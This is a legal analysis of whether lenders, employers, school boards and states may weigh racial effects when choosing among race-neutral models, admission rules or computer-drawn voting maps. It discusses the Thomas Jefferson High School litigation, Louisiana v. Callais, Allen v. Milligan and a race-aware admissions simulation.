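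Both cases support Kim's conclusion, but a lender that drops Model A solely because of its racial gap would have a weaker defense than either city. Buffalo had spent more than a year preparing its revision, and an expert had found that the old exam, which was based on a 30-year-old job analysis, was invalid. Mount Vernon had only paused to get legal advice. The Second Circuit also relied partly on the idea that updating an exam does not create a "materially significant disadvantage", but in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Title VII plaintiffs need to show only some harm, not significant harm.

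A developer can reduce the risk by separating the decision to retire a model from the choice of its replacement. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), an article in the Florida State University Law Review, argues that different legal requirements apply to dropping an old process and adopting a new one. A lender might retire Model A because its training data are out of date, then consider racial effects when choosing a replacement. That decision resembles an ordinary choice among models before launch. The separation helps much less if the lender retired Model A only because of its racial gap.

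### Four moments to act

The table applies the two main readings to an employer that acts because of a model's racial results. The broad reading treats any such action as disparate treatment. Kim's narrow reading does so only if the action upsets the settled expectations of identifiable people. "Unlawful" means unlawful unless the employer has a strong basis in evidence.

| Action | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
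|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model before launch | Doubtful | Safe |
| Replacing a deployed model for future applicants | Unlawful | Safe in most cases |
| Rescoring people already scored | Unlawful | Doubtful, and unlawful if people lose results they relied on |
| Withdrawing offers | Unlawful | Unlawful |

On the broad reading of *Ricci*, choosing a model before launch is doubtful rather than clearly unlawful, because any reading has to account for Kennedy's passage on design. A court could limit that passage to making a test fair and still rule against an employer that compared finished models and picked the one with the racial results it wanted.

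On the narrow reading, replacing a deployed model is riskier if the employer has published its criteria and people have prepared to meet them. The employer could lower that risk by announcing the change in advance and finishing pending applications under the old model.

The legal risk of rescoring depends on whether anyone loses a loan or a job as a result. In the simplest version of the lending example, replacing Model A's decisions with Model B's would take approvals from 20 white applicants. A lender with enough money could instead honor all of Model A's approvals and also lend to the 40 Black applicants whom only Model B approves. Nobody would lose a loan, so a white plaintiff would struggle to show an injury. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies cannot do this, and it must also consider Kennedy's remark about the 30/70 formula.

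Withdrawing offers goes further than New Haven did, because the city had not yet promoted anyone. The safer course is to honor the offers and use the new model starting with the next round of applications.

A search for alternatives can also produce the evidence that New Haven lacked. Suppose an employer's current model has a large racial gap, and careful testing on new data shows that another model predicts job performance equally well with a much smaller gap. A rejected applicant could win a disparate impact case by showing that the employer knew of the second model and refused to adopt it. The employer would therefore have a strong basis for expecting liability if it kept the first model. This would give it a defense for replacing that model, even on the broad reading. The defense is weaker if the second model costs more or predicts slightly worse. Since the CFPB's 2026 rule, most lenders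 outside the mortgage market can no longer rely on this defense under federal law.

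## Selective high schools that changed neutral admission rules

Several school districts have changed the admission rules for selective public schools after officials complained that the schools admitted too few Black and Hispanic students. Unlike New Haven, which discarded the results of an exam people had already taken, these districts changed their rules before the next students applied. Neither the old rules nor the new ones considered an individual applicant's race. Parents sued, and their cases come close to raising the question of whether a public body may consider racial effects when choosing between race-blind rules.

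### How courts look for a racial purpose

Because the rules were neutral, the parents had to prove a discriminatory purpose under the test from *Arlington Heights* (1977). In that case a developer wanted to build racially integrated low-income housing in an almost entirely white suburb of Chicago, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a decision falls more heavily on one race, the history behind it, the events leading up to it, any departure from normal procedure, and what officials said at the time. Race need not have been the main reason for the decision. If it was a motivating factor, the government can still win by proving it would have made the same decision anyway. The village won because the evidence did not show a racial motive. It had zoned the land for single-family houses years earlier and followed its usual procedures.

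The requirement that officials act "because of" an effect on a group, not "in spite of" it, comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts put qualified veterans ahead of everyone else for civil service jobs, and over 98% of the people who could benefit were men. Legislators knew the preference would hurt women, but the Supreme Court upheld it because nothing showed that they had adopted it for that purpose. *Feeney* concerned sex, but courts apply the same rule to race.

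Neither case involved officials who wanted to help a racial minority. *Parents Involved* (2007) came closer to that situation. Seattle and Louisville had used race to assign some pupils to schools, and the Supreme Court struck down both plans, 5–4. Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote, but in the separate opinion cited earlier he approved of choosing school sites with race in mind. He reasoned that officials can make such choices without telling any student that the government defines them by race. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for himself and the other three justices in the majority, expressly took no position on such measures. The four dissenters would have upheld even the racial assignments. Five justices therefore accepted neutral measures with racial aims in 2007, but none of the five is still on the Court.

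### The new admissions rule at Thomas Jefferson High School

Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, known as TJ, is a selective public school in Fairfax County, Virginia. Until 2020, applicants needed a grade average of at least 3.0 and a course in algebra, paid a $100 fee, and took three standardized tests. Those who ranked high enough then took a written exam and submitted two teacher recommendations. In 2019 the student body was 71.5% Asian American and 19.5% white, according to appeals court judges King, Heytens and Rushing (2023) in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. The class admitted in 2020 included ten or fewer Black students, too few for the district to publish the number.

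The district released that figure around the time of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. TJ's principal wrote to families that the school did not reflect the district's racial composition. The school board's chair said the district had to be "explicit" about how it would address the underrepresentation of Black and Hispanic students. A new state budget also required TJ to set diversity goals. In September the superintendent proposed a lottery among students with high grades and showed the board graphs of its likely effect on TJ's racial and economic makeup. The board rejected the lottery and in December 2020 adopted a different plan.

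Under that plan, each public middle school in the area receives places equal to 1.5% of its eighth grade, so a school with 400 eighth graders gets six. Its students compete for those places on grades, a problem-solving essay, a "portrait sheet" describing their skills, and four "experience factors". These factors are eligibility for free or reduced-price meals, learning English as a second language, special education status, and attendance at a middle school that has sent few students to TJ. The remaining applicants compete for about 100 more places. Evaluators see a number instead of a name and do not learn the applicant's race or sex. The board also resolved that the process must not aim for any specific racial mix.

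The 2020 figures below and the count of offers come from Alito (2024), a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*.

| Group | Share of offers, 2020 | Share of applicants, 2021 | Share of offers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 73% | 48.6% | 54.4% |
| White | 17.7% | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| Black | under 3% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
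| Multiracial or other | not given | 6.6% | 4.9% |

TJ had 64 more places in 2021 than in 2020 but made 56 fewer offers to Asian American students, a drop of about 16%. Asian Americans' share of all offers fell by about a quarter. The number of low-income Asian American students admitted, however, rose from one to 51.

### The Fairfax rulings

A parents' group, the Coalition for TJ, sued in 2021, and the trial judge ruled for the group in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (Hilton, 2022). He compared Asian American results before and after the change and found a substantial disparate impact. He inferred a discriminatory purpose from what he saw as a rushed process, from board members' messages, and from the board's requests for racial data. He also reasoned that because places were limited, a plan designed to admit more Black and Hispanic students was necessarily designed to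 admit fewer Asian Americans.

In May 2023, five weeks before the Harvard ruling, a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, reversed by 2–1. Writing for the majority, Judge King held that a court should compare each group's share of offers with its share of applicants, then compare the groups with each other. By that measure, Asian American applicants did better than any other group. King thought using results under the old policy as the baseline would turn the status quo into an "immutable quota".

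King also found no evidence that the board had wanted to reduce the number of Asian American students. He wrote that if the board had wanted more Black and Hispanic students, the effect on Asian Americans was at most a foreseeable consequence, which is not enough under *Feeney*. Verdict's *Fourth Circuit High School Case from Virginia* (2023), a legal commentary critical of the court's baseline, points out that either finding was enough to defeat the parents' claim.

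*Feeney* supports the second finding less firmly than King suggested. Massachusetts wanted to help veterans, most of whom were men, whereas a board that wants more Black and Hispanic students has a racial aim. If Massachusetts had favored veterans in order to hire more men, a court would hardly have treated the harm to women as a side effect. Still, officials can want more students from one group without wanting fewer from another. One test is whether they would have been just as pleased with a plan that added Black and Hispanic students without taking places from anyone. Officials who objected to the size of the Asian American share would have been less pleased with that plan.

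Judge Toby Heytens wrote in a concurrence that the board had rejected every proposal for which it had seen racial projections, and that the superintendent had told it he could not model the plan it adopted. He also noted that board members worried in some of the messages the parents cited that the lottery would hurt Asian American applicants, and that the Coalition itself had proposed a plan that it said would bring in disproportionately more Black and Hispanic students. Heytens added that the justices had spent decades telling schools to try neutral methods before racial ones, and that condemning the neutral methods now would be a "judicial bait-and-switch."

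Judge Allison Rushing dissented, arguing that the majority had refused to look past the policy's "neutral varnish". She pointed to the board's resolution, the racial data it requested, the means it chose and its members' private discussions as proof that it had set out to change the school's racial composition. She also objected to the majority's baseline, arguing that it would allow a legislature to openly set out to cut one group's success rate from 90% to 30%, as long as no other group did better than 30%.

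The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, wrote that the Fourth Circuit had in essence allowed intentional discrimination "so long as it is not too severe". He imagined a school district where 15% of students are Black but 10 of the 12 players on the basketball team are Black. The principal complains that there are too many Black players, and the coach finds a neutral pretext for removing five of them. The remaining five would still be about 42% of the original team, well above the Black share of students, so the Fourth Circuit would find no harm.

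The example is a good argument against the baseline but is less useful on the question of purpose, because the principal in the story states the aim that the Fairfax board denied having. Alito said he would not have decided whether the trial judge had read the evidence correctly.

### Boston and New York

Boston has three selective "exam schools". For 2021 its School Committee suspended the entrance exam because of the pandemic, filled a fifth of the places by grades citywide, and divided the rest among zip codes, within which students competed on grades. The evidence of a racial motive was stronger than in Fairfax. Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), lawyers for a Maryland parents' group, recount in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that a trial judge found that three of the seven committee members harbored some form of racial animus. The judge also wrote that the committee chose the plan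 "precisely because of" its effect on racial demographics.

The city still won. In December 2023 the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, followed the Fourth Circuit and held that white and Asian American students had not suffered a relevant disparate impact. It also found that the Harvard ruling, issued that June, had not changed the law on facially neutral admissions policies. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, and Alito and Thomas dissented again. Justice Gorsuch shared their concerns about the First Circuit's analysis and urged lower courts to consider them, but he noted that Boston had already replaced the plan.

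New York's specialized high schools admit most students by a single test. The Discovery program offers summer classes and a place to some disadvantaged students who score just below the cutoff. In 2018 the city expanded Discovery to a fifth of places and restricted it to students from high-poverty schools. Poor students at schools just under the poverty threshold became ineligible, and a group of Chinese American organizations and parents alleged that the city had set the threshold to exclude Asian Americans. But in some years the number of Asian Americans admitted rose.

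The Second Circuit held in 2024 that this increase did not defeat the claim. If the city had excluded even some students because of their race, it could not avoid strict scrutiny by showing that the group as a whole had done well. The court did not decide whether the city had a racial motive. It sent the case back to the lower court, where it was still pending in mid-2026. In 2026 the Third Circuit took a similar view in a case about selective schools in Philadelphia. It accepted that a fall in a group's overall success can prove a discriminatory effect but held that plaintiffs may also prove one in other ways.

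### Is a group harmed if it still does better than average?

The Fourth Circuit's baseline fits an ordinary disparate impact case, where intent does not matter. In an *Arlington Heights* case, the plaintiff alleges that officials deliberately made things worse for a group, which can happen whatever the group's share of offers was before. If officials cut that share from 73% to 54% because they disliked the group's members, the students who lost places as a result would have a strong complaint even if the group made up only 49% of applicants.

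Supporters of the applicant-pool baseline reply that almost any new admission rule changes racial shares, so a before-and-after comparison would expose every reform to a lawsuit. Heytens used *Washington v. Davis* to make this point. The Constitution did not require the District of Columbia to drop its police exam, but he did not think it would have stopped officials from dropping it if they had come to doubt its merits. The objection is weaker if a fall in a group's share only allows the court to consider purpose, which the plaintiff would still have to prove.

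A before-and-after comparison also has a practical flaw, because the two years' applicants are different groups of students. TJ received nearly 1,000 more applications in 2021, after the board had abolished the fee and the tests. The fairest comparison would apply both rules to the same applicants. TJ could not do that because nobody in 2021 took the old tests, but an organization that keeps both of its models can do it easily.

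The Supreme Court has now agreed to settle the question in a case from Montgomery County, Maryland. To enter a lottery for a place in one of the county's four selective middle school programs, a student must score at or above the 85th percentile on a standardized test among students at schools with similar poverty levels. Asian American students are concentrated in the more affluent schools, where the standard is higher. Roper and colleagues calculate that a student at one of the most affluent schools must reach the 93rd percentile of the whole district in math to qualify for the science programs, while a student at one of the poorest schools needs only the 60th.

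In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit rejected the parents' suit because Asian American students' share of places was not below their share of applicants. On October 19 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. It limited review to whether a plaintiff must show an aggregate disparate impact on a racial group, measured against that group's share of the applicant pool (Supreme Court docket, 2026). The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the county's on January 19, 2027. Modan (2026), in *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies*, expects the ruling to resolve the disagreement among the appeals courts.

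In *Brief in Opposition*, the county's lawyers, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026), argue that there is little for the Supreme Court to settle because all the appeals courts require some disparate impact before applying strict scrutiny. They add that the county adopted the lottery because the pandemic had made its in-person exam impractical, and that the trial judge found no plausible allegation of a discriminatory purpose. If the parents win, the decision could revive their lawsuit, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). They would still have to persuade the lower courts that the county had a discriminatory purpose.

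The Maryland case matters to Fairfax because the same appeals court's rulings bind it. The dispute in Fairfax had already reopened in May 2025, when Virginia's attorney general concluded that TJ's policy discriminated against Asian American students and the US Department of Education began a Title VI investigation. The Coalition for TJ and other groups have filed a joint brief in the Maryland case.

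### Neutral means with a racial goal

A ruling on the baseline alone would not settle the harder question of whether officials have a discriminatory purpose when they choose a neutral rule because they want more Black and Hispanic students.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr defends neutral policies in *The Magnet-School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (2024). She argues that the challengers are asking for a major change in the law, from a ban on racial means to a ban on racial goals, with consequences far beyond schools. For example, if a health department noticed a high death rate among Black mothers and decided to open clinics where most of them live, it might have to defend that decision under strict scrutiny. Deborah Hellman, a law professor who also writes about algorithmic fairness, defends neutral policies too in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024).

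Their position depends on distinguishing the purpose of correcting a disparity from that of excluding people. One argument for this distinction is that a neutral rule is suspect only because of the reason it was adopted, so a court has to judge whether that reason is bad.

Opponents answer that the Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to benign racial classifications partly because judges cannot reliably tell good racial motives from bad ones. They say the motive behind a neutral rule is no easier to judge. In an early article against neutral means, Brian Fitzpatrick (2001) argued that the racial aim behind Texas's top-tenth admissions law should trigger strict scrutiny. In their *Amicus Brief* in the Maryland case, Morenoff, Shapiro and Burrus (2026) object to criteria that a district "crafted with an eye toward racial outcomes", even though the criteria do not mention race. Opponents also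 cite the Court's warning in the Harvard ruling against doing indirectly what the Constitution forbids directly.

Under the opponents' theory, if a court struck down TJ's policy, it would also be unlawful for the board to restore the old tests because it wanted the previous racial mix back. The board would need another reason, such as a belief that the tests identify the best students. Two boards could then adopt the same rule and get opposite results in court because of what their members had written to each other.

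Supporters of the TJ plan would face an equally awkward case if the board of a mostly Black selective school reserved places for each middle school because it wanted more white students. Anyone who defends the TJ plan because its means were neutral would have to defend this plan too, or explain why the law should distinguish between the two goals. A supporter could reasonably answer that the TJ plan removes a barrier while the other protects an advantage, but a court would then have to decide which groups face barriers, a task the Supreme Court's current majority is unlikely to welcome.

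### A public agency that picks Model B

Suppose a city, instead of a private lender, uses the models in the earlier example to make small-business loans. The Equal Protection Clause binds the city directly. White applicants are 80% of the pool and receive 600 of the 660 approvals (91%) under Model A and 580 of the 680 (85%) under Model B. As with Asian American students at TJ, their share of approvals falls but remains above their share of applicants.

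In the First or Fourth Circuit, a white applicant who challenged the switch to Model B would probably lose at once, whatever the city's records showed about its motives. In the Second Circuit, the applicant could argue that the city had refused particular people for a racial reason, and the court would have to examine the city's purpose.

On that issue, some of the facts that most help the Fairfax board also help the city. The city applies the same criteria to everyone, its model does not use race as an input, and it chooses the model before people apply. Its position is also better in two respects. TJ had a fixed number of places, while the city can lend to more people if it has the money. The Fairfax board also gave up tests that many parents considered the fairest measure of merit, while the city gives up no accuracy by choosing between Models A and B, which are equally accurate.

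The city's problem is that it would know more about the racial effects of its choice than the TJ board did. Heytens gave weight to the fact that the board had no racial projections for the plan it adopted. The city would have a table showing the selection rates of both models, and perhaps an email saying it chose Model B because the gap was smaller. Running both models on every new applicant would measure the effect of the change far better than TJ's yearly statistics did. But it would also identify the applicants who lost out because of the change, and a plaintiff's lawyer could seek them as clients.

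The city could more easily prove that it would have picked Model B anyway if it had a second reason for the choice. Model B approves 580 applicants who would repay, ten more than Model A. A city that created the program to expand access to credit could prefer Model B for that reason. Its defense would be much stronger if it had written the goal down before it saw the racial results.

If the Supreme Court rejects the applicant-pool baseline, cities in Maryland, Virginia and Massachusetts will lose their quickest defense. A court there would have to ask why the city chose Model B, and the Supreme Court has not yet decided whether choosing a model because it has a smaller racial gap is unlawful.

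## Computer-drawn voting maps and the Callais decision

Courts have judged choices among computer-generated alternatives most often in redistricting. After each census, states redraw their congressional districts, and a computer can now produce thousands or millions of possible maps and count the Black and white voters in each district. Race does not appear on the maps, but whoever picks one can know in advance how it will affect Black voters' chances of electing the candidates they prefer.

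### Awareness and predominance

The constitutional limit on using race in maps comes from two 1990s cases. Before *Shaw v. Reno* (1993), North Carolina, whose voting-age population was 20% Black, had drawn a second majority-Black district among its 12. The Supreme Court later described the district as 160 miles long and, for much of its length, no wider than a highway corridor. Before *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), Georgia had added two majority-Black districts to its existing one, and one of them joined four distant urban centers across hundreds of miles of countryside. Both states thought federal law required the extra districts. The Court allowed the suit against North Carolina to proceed and upheld a ruling against Georgia.

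Under *Miller*, strict scrutiny applies if race was the predominant factor in a legislature's decision to place a significant number of voters inside or outside a district. Challengers usually prove this by showing that legislators put race ahead of ordinary criteria such as compactness and county lines. Awareness of race is not enough, because legislators nearly always know where people of each race live. The injury is unusual because nobody loses the right to vote. The Court objected to the state sorting voters on the assumption that people of one race think alike, and Roberts later raised a similar objection to stereotyping at Harvard.

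A map can also be unlawful because it gives Black voters too little influence. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), Black residents made up a third of Mobile, Alabama, but had never elected a candidate of their choice to its three-member commission. They lost their case because they could not prove a discriminatory purpose. Congress responded in 1982 by amending Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover practices that result in unequal opportunity, whatever their purpose, which makes Section 2 resemble disparate impact law. The amendment also states that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population.

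*Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) set out what challengers must show under the amended law. The minority group must be large and compact enough to form a majority in another reasonably drawn district, its members must tend to vote together, and the white majority must vote as a bloc that usually defeats the minority's preferred candidates. A court then considers all the circumstances. To meet the first requirement, challengers submit alternative maps, as a disparate impact claimant might submit a less discriminatory algorithm.

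### Alabama's race-neutral benchmark

The Supreme Court decided *Allen v. Milligan* on June 8, 2023, three weeks before the Harvard ruling. Black residents were about a quarter of Alabama's voting-age population but a majority in only one of its seven congressional districts. The challengers offered 11 maps, each with two majority-Black districts. One expert's maps were generally more compact than the state's, and some of the 11 split no more counties than the state's map did. Voting was sharply polarized by race. Candidates preferred by Black voters received an average of 92.3% of the Black vote and 15.4% of the white vote.

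Alabama wanted courts to use a "race-neutral benchmark" instead. A computer would generate millions of maps that followed the ordinary criteria and ignored race, and the court would find the median or average number of majority-Black districts among them. Alabama argued that if the state's own map had a similar number, that map could not have harmed anyone on account of race. The mathematician Moon Duchin, one of the challengers' experts, had earlier generated two million maps of Alabama without using race for an academic study, and none of them had two majority-Black districts.

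Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas thought this evidence should have decided the case. He wrote in dissent that anyone claiming a map dilutes votes has to answer the question "Diluted relative to what benchmark?", and he considered only a race-neutral benchmark acceptable.

Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, rejected the proposal because Section 2 prohibits discriminatory results, so a map can violate it even if its author never thought about race. He also doubted that courts could rely so heavily on simulations. Duchin's two million maps used old census data and left out some of the traditional criteria. Nobody could say how many maps were enough, or how a program should weigh compactness against keeping communities together. Alabama has at least trillions of trillions of possible maps, so two million is a tiny sample.

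The same problem would arise with models. Suppose the lender in the earlier example trains 1,000 equally accurate models and finds a median gap in selection rates of 40 percentage points. Model A, with a gap of 45 points, looks ordinary, and Model B, with a gap of 22.5, looks exceptional. But the median depends on which inputs and types of model the lender tried and how much difference in accuracy it tolerates. A lender that tried only small variations on Model A would get a median close to Model A's gap.

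Alabama also argued that the challengers could not base their own maps on race. Roberts replied that they had to consider race to show whether another majority-Black district was possible. He wrote, "The line that we have long drawn is between consciousness and predominance." Bill Cooper, one of the challengers' mapmakers, had testified that race was one of several things he considered and did not predominate.

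That sentence helps anyone defending model choice, but only four justices supported it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who supplied the fifth vote, joined all of the opinion except the part that contains it (Supreme Court, 2023). Kavanaugh wrote separately that even if Congress could authorize race-based redistricting for a time, that authority might not last indefinitely. Alabama had not raised the point, so he left it for another case.

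### Louisiana's second district

The next case came from Louisiana, which has six congressional seats and a population about one-third Black. After federal courts found that a map with one majority-Black district probably violated Section 2, the legislature in 2024 adopted a map with two. The new district ran diagonally across the state from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, a shape legislators said they chose partly to protect Republican incumbents. Voters who described themselves as "non-African American" sued, and a three-judge court held that race had predominated.

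On April 29, 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in an opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. States had long defended majority-Black districts by arguing that the Voting Rights Act required them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the Court revised the standards for claims under Section 2 of the Act and applied them to Louisiana. Under the revised standards, Section 2 had not required a second majority-Black district, so the state had no compelling interest that could justify its use of race.

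The revised standards make Section 2 claims much harder to prove. The Court restated them five weeks later in an order in the Alabama case, *Allen v. Milligan* (2026).

| What challengers must show | *Milligan* (2023) | After *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of their alternative map | Reasonably drawn by traditional criteria | Meets all the state's legitimate goals, including political ones, "just as well" as the state's map |
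| Use of race in drawing it | Allowed if race did not predominate, according to four justices | Not allowed as a districting criterion |
| Racially polarized voting | Black and white voters consistently prefer different candidates | Party affiliation cannot explain the difference |

The first requirement is especially hard to meet because *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) bars federal courts from hearing challenges to partisan gerrymandering. If most Black voters in a state support Democrats, another majority-Black district will usually elect another Democrat. A legislature that says it wants to elect as many Republicans as possible can reject the alternative map for failing to serve that goal.

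Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the majority had in effect turned Section 2 into a test of intent, although Congress had amended the law in 1982 to remove such a test. Alito wrote that Section 2 "does not demand a finding of intentional discrimination", and Kagan replied in a footnote that this would be welcome news if true. A commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, agrees with Kagan that the decision reduces Section 2 to the constitutional ban on purposeful vote dilution. Alito is right that challengers formally need not prove what legislators were thinking. But they must offer a map that meets every goal the state chooses to name, and they will rarely succeed unless those goals are pretexts, so Kagan's description is close in practice.

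Upstart and its monitor had a similar dispute over how closely an alternative must match the baseline. *Callais* settles the question for maps in the defendant's favor, and the Justice Department has since argued for a comparable standard in employment.

### Did the Court abandon the predominance test?

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel cites *Callais* for the much broader proposition that strict scrutiny applies whenever race "played a role" in a government actor's decision. On that reading, even a minor racial consideration would trigger strict scrutiny, so a city that compared two models by race before picking one would have to show a compelling interest.

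The sentence it quotes has a narrower meaning in Alito's opinion, where it describes the Court's cases outside redistricting and does not set a new test for maps. The Office also changed the verb from the past tense to the present, which makes an account of earlier decisions sound like a general rule. Alito wrote that the Court was not overruling *Milligan*, and he condemned Louisiana's map as a racial gerrymander, the kind of violation *Shaw* and *Miller* defined. The predominance test therefore appears to survive for maps that a state adopts.

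*Callais* did replace it for the maps that challengers offer as alternatives, which may not use race as a districting criterion, even a minor one. This rule governs what counts as evidence under Section 2, not when a state's decision triggers strict scrutiny.

The narrower reading is less reassuring for developers than it might seem. If predominance is a special rule for redistricting maps, an opponent of model choice can argue that the stricter rule governs everything else, including lending and hiring.

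But the Court's leading cases on race outside redistricting mostly concerned governments that treated particular people or businesses differently by race, as the admissions programs did. A sentence summing up those cases does not settle whether a neutral rule is lawful, which courts decide under the *Arlington Heights* test. Taken literally, the broad version would also forbid the recruitment of Black officers that the Court counted in the police department's favor in *Washington v. Davis*. The Court probably did not mean to do that in a passing description.

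### The Alabama order of June 2026

After losing in 2023, Alabama adopted another map with only one majority-Black district. A trial court found that the state had intentionally discriminated, and it imposed a different map for the 2024 election. The ACLU's *Supreme Court Reinstates Racially Discriminatory Map for Alabama’s 2026 Congressional Elections* (2026) describes that map as race-neutral and drawn by an independent special master. The ACLU represents some of the challengers, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor also wrote that the map was drawn without reference to race.

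On May 11, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the trial court's ruling and told the trial court to reconsider in light of *Callais*. The trial court blocked Alabama's map again on May 26. The state asked for a stay, with support from the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Applicant* (2026), and on June 2 the Supreme Court granted one over the dissents of Sotomayor, Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. The order is preliminary, but in it the Court predicted that Alabama will probably win.

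One of its grounds shows how much the law had changed. Alabama objected that the challengers' map split the Gulf Coast, which the state regards as a single community. In 2023 the Court found that argument unpersuasive, noting that only two witnesses supported it and that the state's own map split another community, the Black Belt. In 2026 the majority treated keeping the Gulf Coast together as a legitimate goal that the challengers' alternative had to serve as well as the state's map did, along with keeping incumbents out of the same district. It did not weigh the Black Belt against either goal.

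Sotomayor replied that the state had written its criteria to produce this result. The trial court had found that Alabama departed sharply from its usual guidelines and that its new rules made it "mathematically impossible" to draw a second district where Black voters could elect their candidate. Black and colleagues worry that a company could do the same through its choice of performance measure.

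The majority also faulted the trial court for treating Alabama's disagreement with an earlier order as proof of racial animus. Courts must presume that legislators acted in good faith and must resolve ambiguous evidence in their favor. In principle, the presumption should also protect a city council that adopts a neutral rule its opponents consider a favor to Black residents. But it would do little to protect a council that wrote in its records that it chose Model B for its smaller racial gap.

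The special master's map is one of the closest examples in any court case of the practice developers want to defend. It was drawn without reference to race, but the trial court had ordered a second district in which Black voters would have a real opportunity to elect their candidate, so someone had to check the finished map's racial effects to know whether it complied. Such a district need not have a Black majority, so the map is consistent with Duchin's two million maps. The Supreme Court neither approved nor criticized this method. It stayed the order because it thought Alabama's own map was probably lawful.

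### Selecting a map and selecting a model

*Callais* leaves a puzzle that matters for both maps and models. Challengers may not use race as a criterion when drawing an alternative map, but they must still show that it contains an additional majority-minority district. They can show this only by counting voters by race after drawing the map.

Imagine that a computer draws 10,000 maps without racial data. One district has a Black majority in 9,700 of them, and two do in the other 300. The challengers' lawyer submits one of the 300. The program did not use race to draw any line, but the lawyer chose the map for its racial makeup. A state could argue that filtering maps by race is just a slower way of drawing them by race, and that argument gets stronger the rarer such maps are. The lawyer could answer that every line follows neutral criteria, and that comparing finished maps is the only way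 to provide the proof the law requires. If a court accepted the lawyer's answer, developers could cite the ruling to support choosing among finished models.

Maps and models can both be neutral on their face, come from a large set of candidates, and have racial effects that appear only in the aggregate. But a map is harder to defend in other ways. Officials know who lives on each block when they draw district lines, so they can move particular people into a district because of their race, whereas a developer does not know who will apply next. A map also assigns voters to districts by where they live, without measuring anything about them, while a model scores people on criteria such as income and debts. So if courts tolerate awareness of race in drawing districts, they have some reason to tolerate it in choosing a model.

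Yet the Court was tolerant largely because legislators cannot avoid knowing the racial makeup of neighborhoods. A lender doesn't have to know its applicants' race, and often can only estimate it with deliberate effort. Being refused a loan is also a more tangible loss than being moved to a different congressional district.

Even if a court applied the predominance test to models, the result would depend on how the developer searched for a model. In *Milligan*, Roberts described race as predominating when neutral considerations enter only after the racial decision is made. That describes a developer who first fixes equal selection rates and then looks for the most accurate model that achieves them. A developer who first sets an accuracy standard and compares racial gaps only among models that meet it has a much better defense, though the gap may still be the only reason for choosing Model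 B over Model A.

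## Models that use race directly: an admissions experiment and Meta's advertising system

Alabama's special master drew a map without reference to race, and a lender that chooses Model B leaves race out of the model. Other methods let race affect the decision about each person. Some of them predict more accurately than race-blind methods, so banning them makes predictions less accurate. Four scholars measured this loss in a simulation of college admissions.

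### The admissions experiment

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, used a federal survey that followed a national sample of students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. They kept the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They used high school records, including tests in math, reading, science and social studies, to predict how well each student would do in college, and counted a grade point average (GPA) below 2.75 as a poor result.

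The race-blind model did not use students' race. For the preprocessed model, the researchers first adjusted the data so that Black and white students had the same average on every high school measure. The race-aware model took race as an input.

The researchers then ranked Black and white students on separate lists and varied how far down the Black students' list an imaginary college would go. Going further down admits more Black students but also raises the share of the class with low grades. Black students were about 10% of the sample. When the researchers held the share of admitted students with a GPA below 2.75 at 14%, Black students made up 7% of the class under the race-blind model, 11% under the preprocessed model and 19% under the race-aware model.

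The race-aware model did better because the same high school record predicted different college results for Black and white students. A race-blind model has to use the same relationship between test scores and college results for everyone, and with nine white students for every Black student in the data, that relationship mostly reflects white students. The race-blind model put some Black students in the second-highest of ten risk groups when they belonged in the lowest. As a result, it passed over Black students who would have done well and admitted others who did worse. The race-aware model moved some Black students up the ranking and others down, rather than giving them all a fixed bonus.

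Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a sales firm whose managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest rating. A model without data on sex uses the ratings because they help predict sales, so it underestimates women's sales. With data on sex, the model can learn to ignore the ratings for women and keep using them for men.

The mechanism is more certain than the size of the effect. The race-aware model's training data included only 469 Black students, and the students in the sample attended many different colleges, where the same GPA can mean different things. Also, only the predictions were race-blind in the first version, because it still used separate lists. A college that ranked everyone on one list by the race-blind scores could not choose its share of Black students, which might not be 7%.

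### Why a university cannot use the race-aware model

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote while *Grutter* still allowed universities to consider race to promote diversity. Even then, they doubted that the law would let a model use race to improve its predictions. They expected courts to be very uncomfortable with the idea, though they thought this discomfort might be a mistake.

The Harvard ruling removed most of the doubt about whether these models are unlawful. In the race-aware model, race could decide whether some applicants got in, which is the kind of "determinative tip" that Roberts described. The separate lists are even harder to defend because they let the university choose the racial mix of the students it admits. The preprocessed model is no safer, since the university would need to know a new applicant's race to adjust that person's scores.

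The university could answer one of Roberts's objections. He held that courts could not measure Harvard's goals, but anyone can check whether a model predicts grades. The university's answers to his other objections would be weaker. Places are limited, so a student who gains one because of race displaces another. The model also uses the outcomes of other people of the same race to interpret an applicant's test score, which a court could easily call stereotyping.

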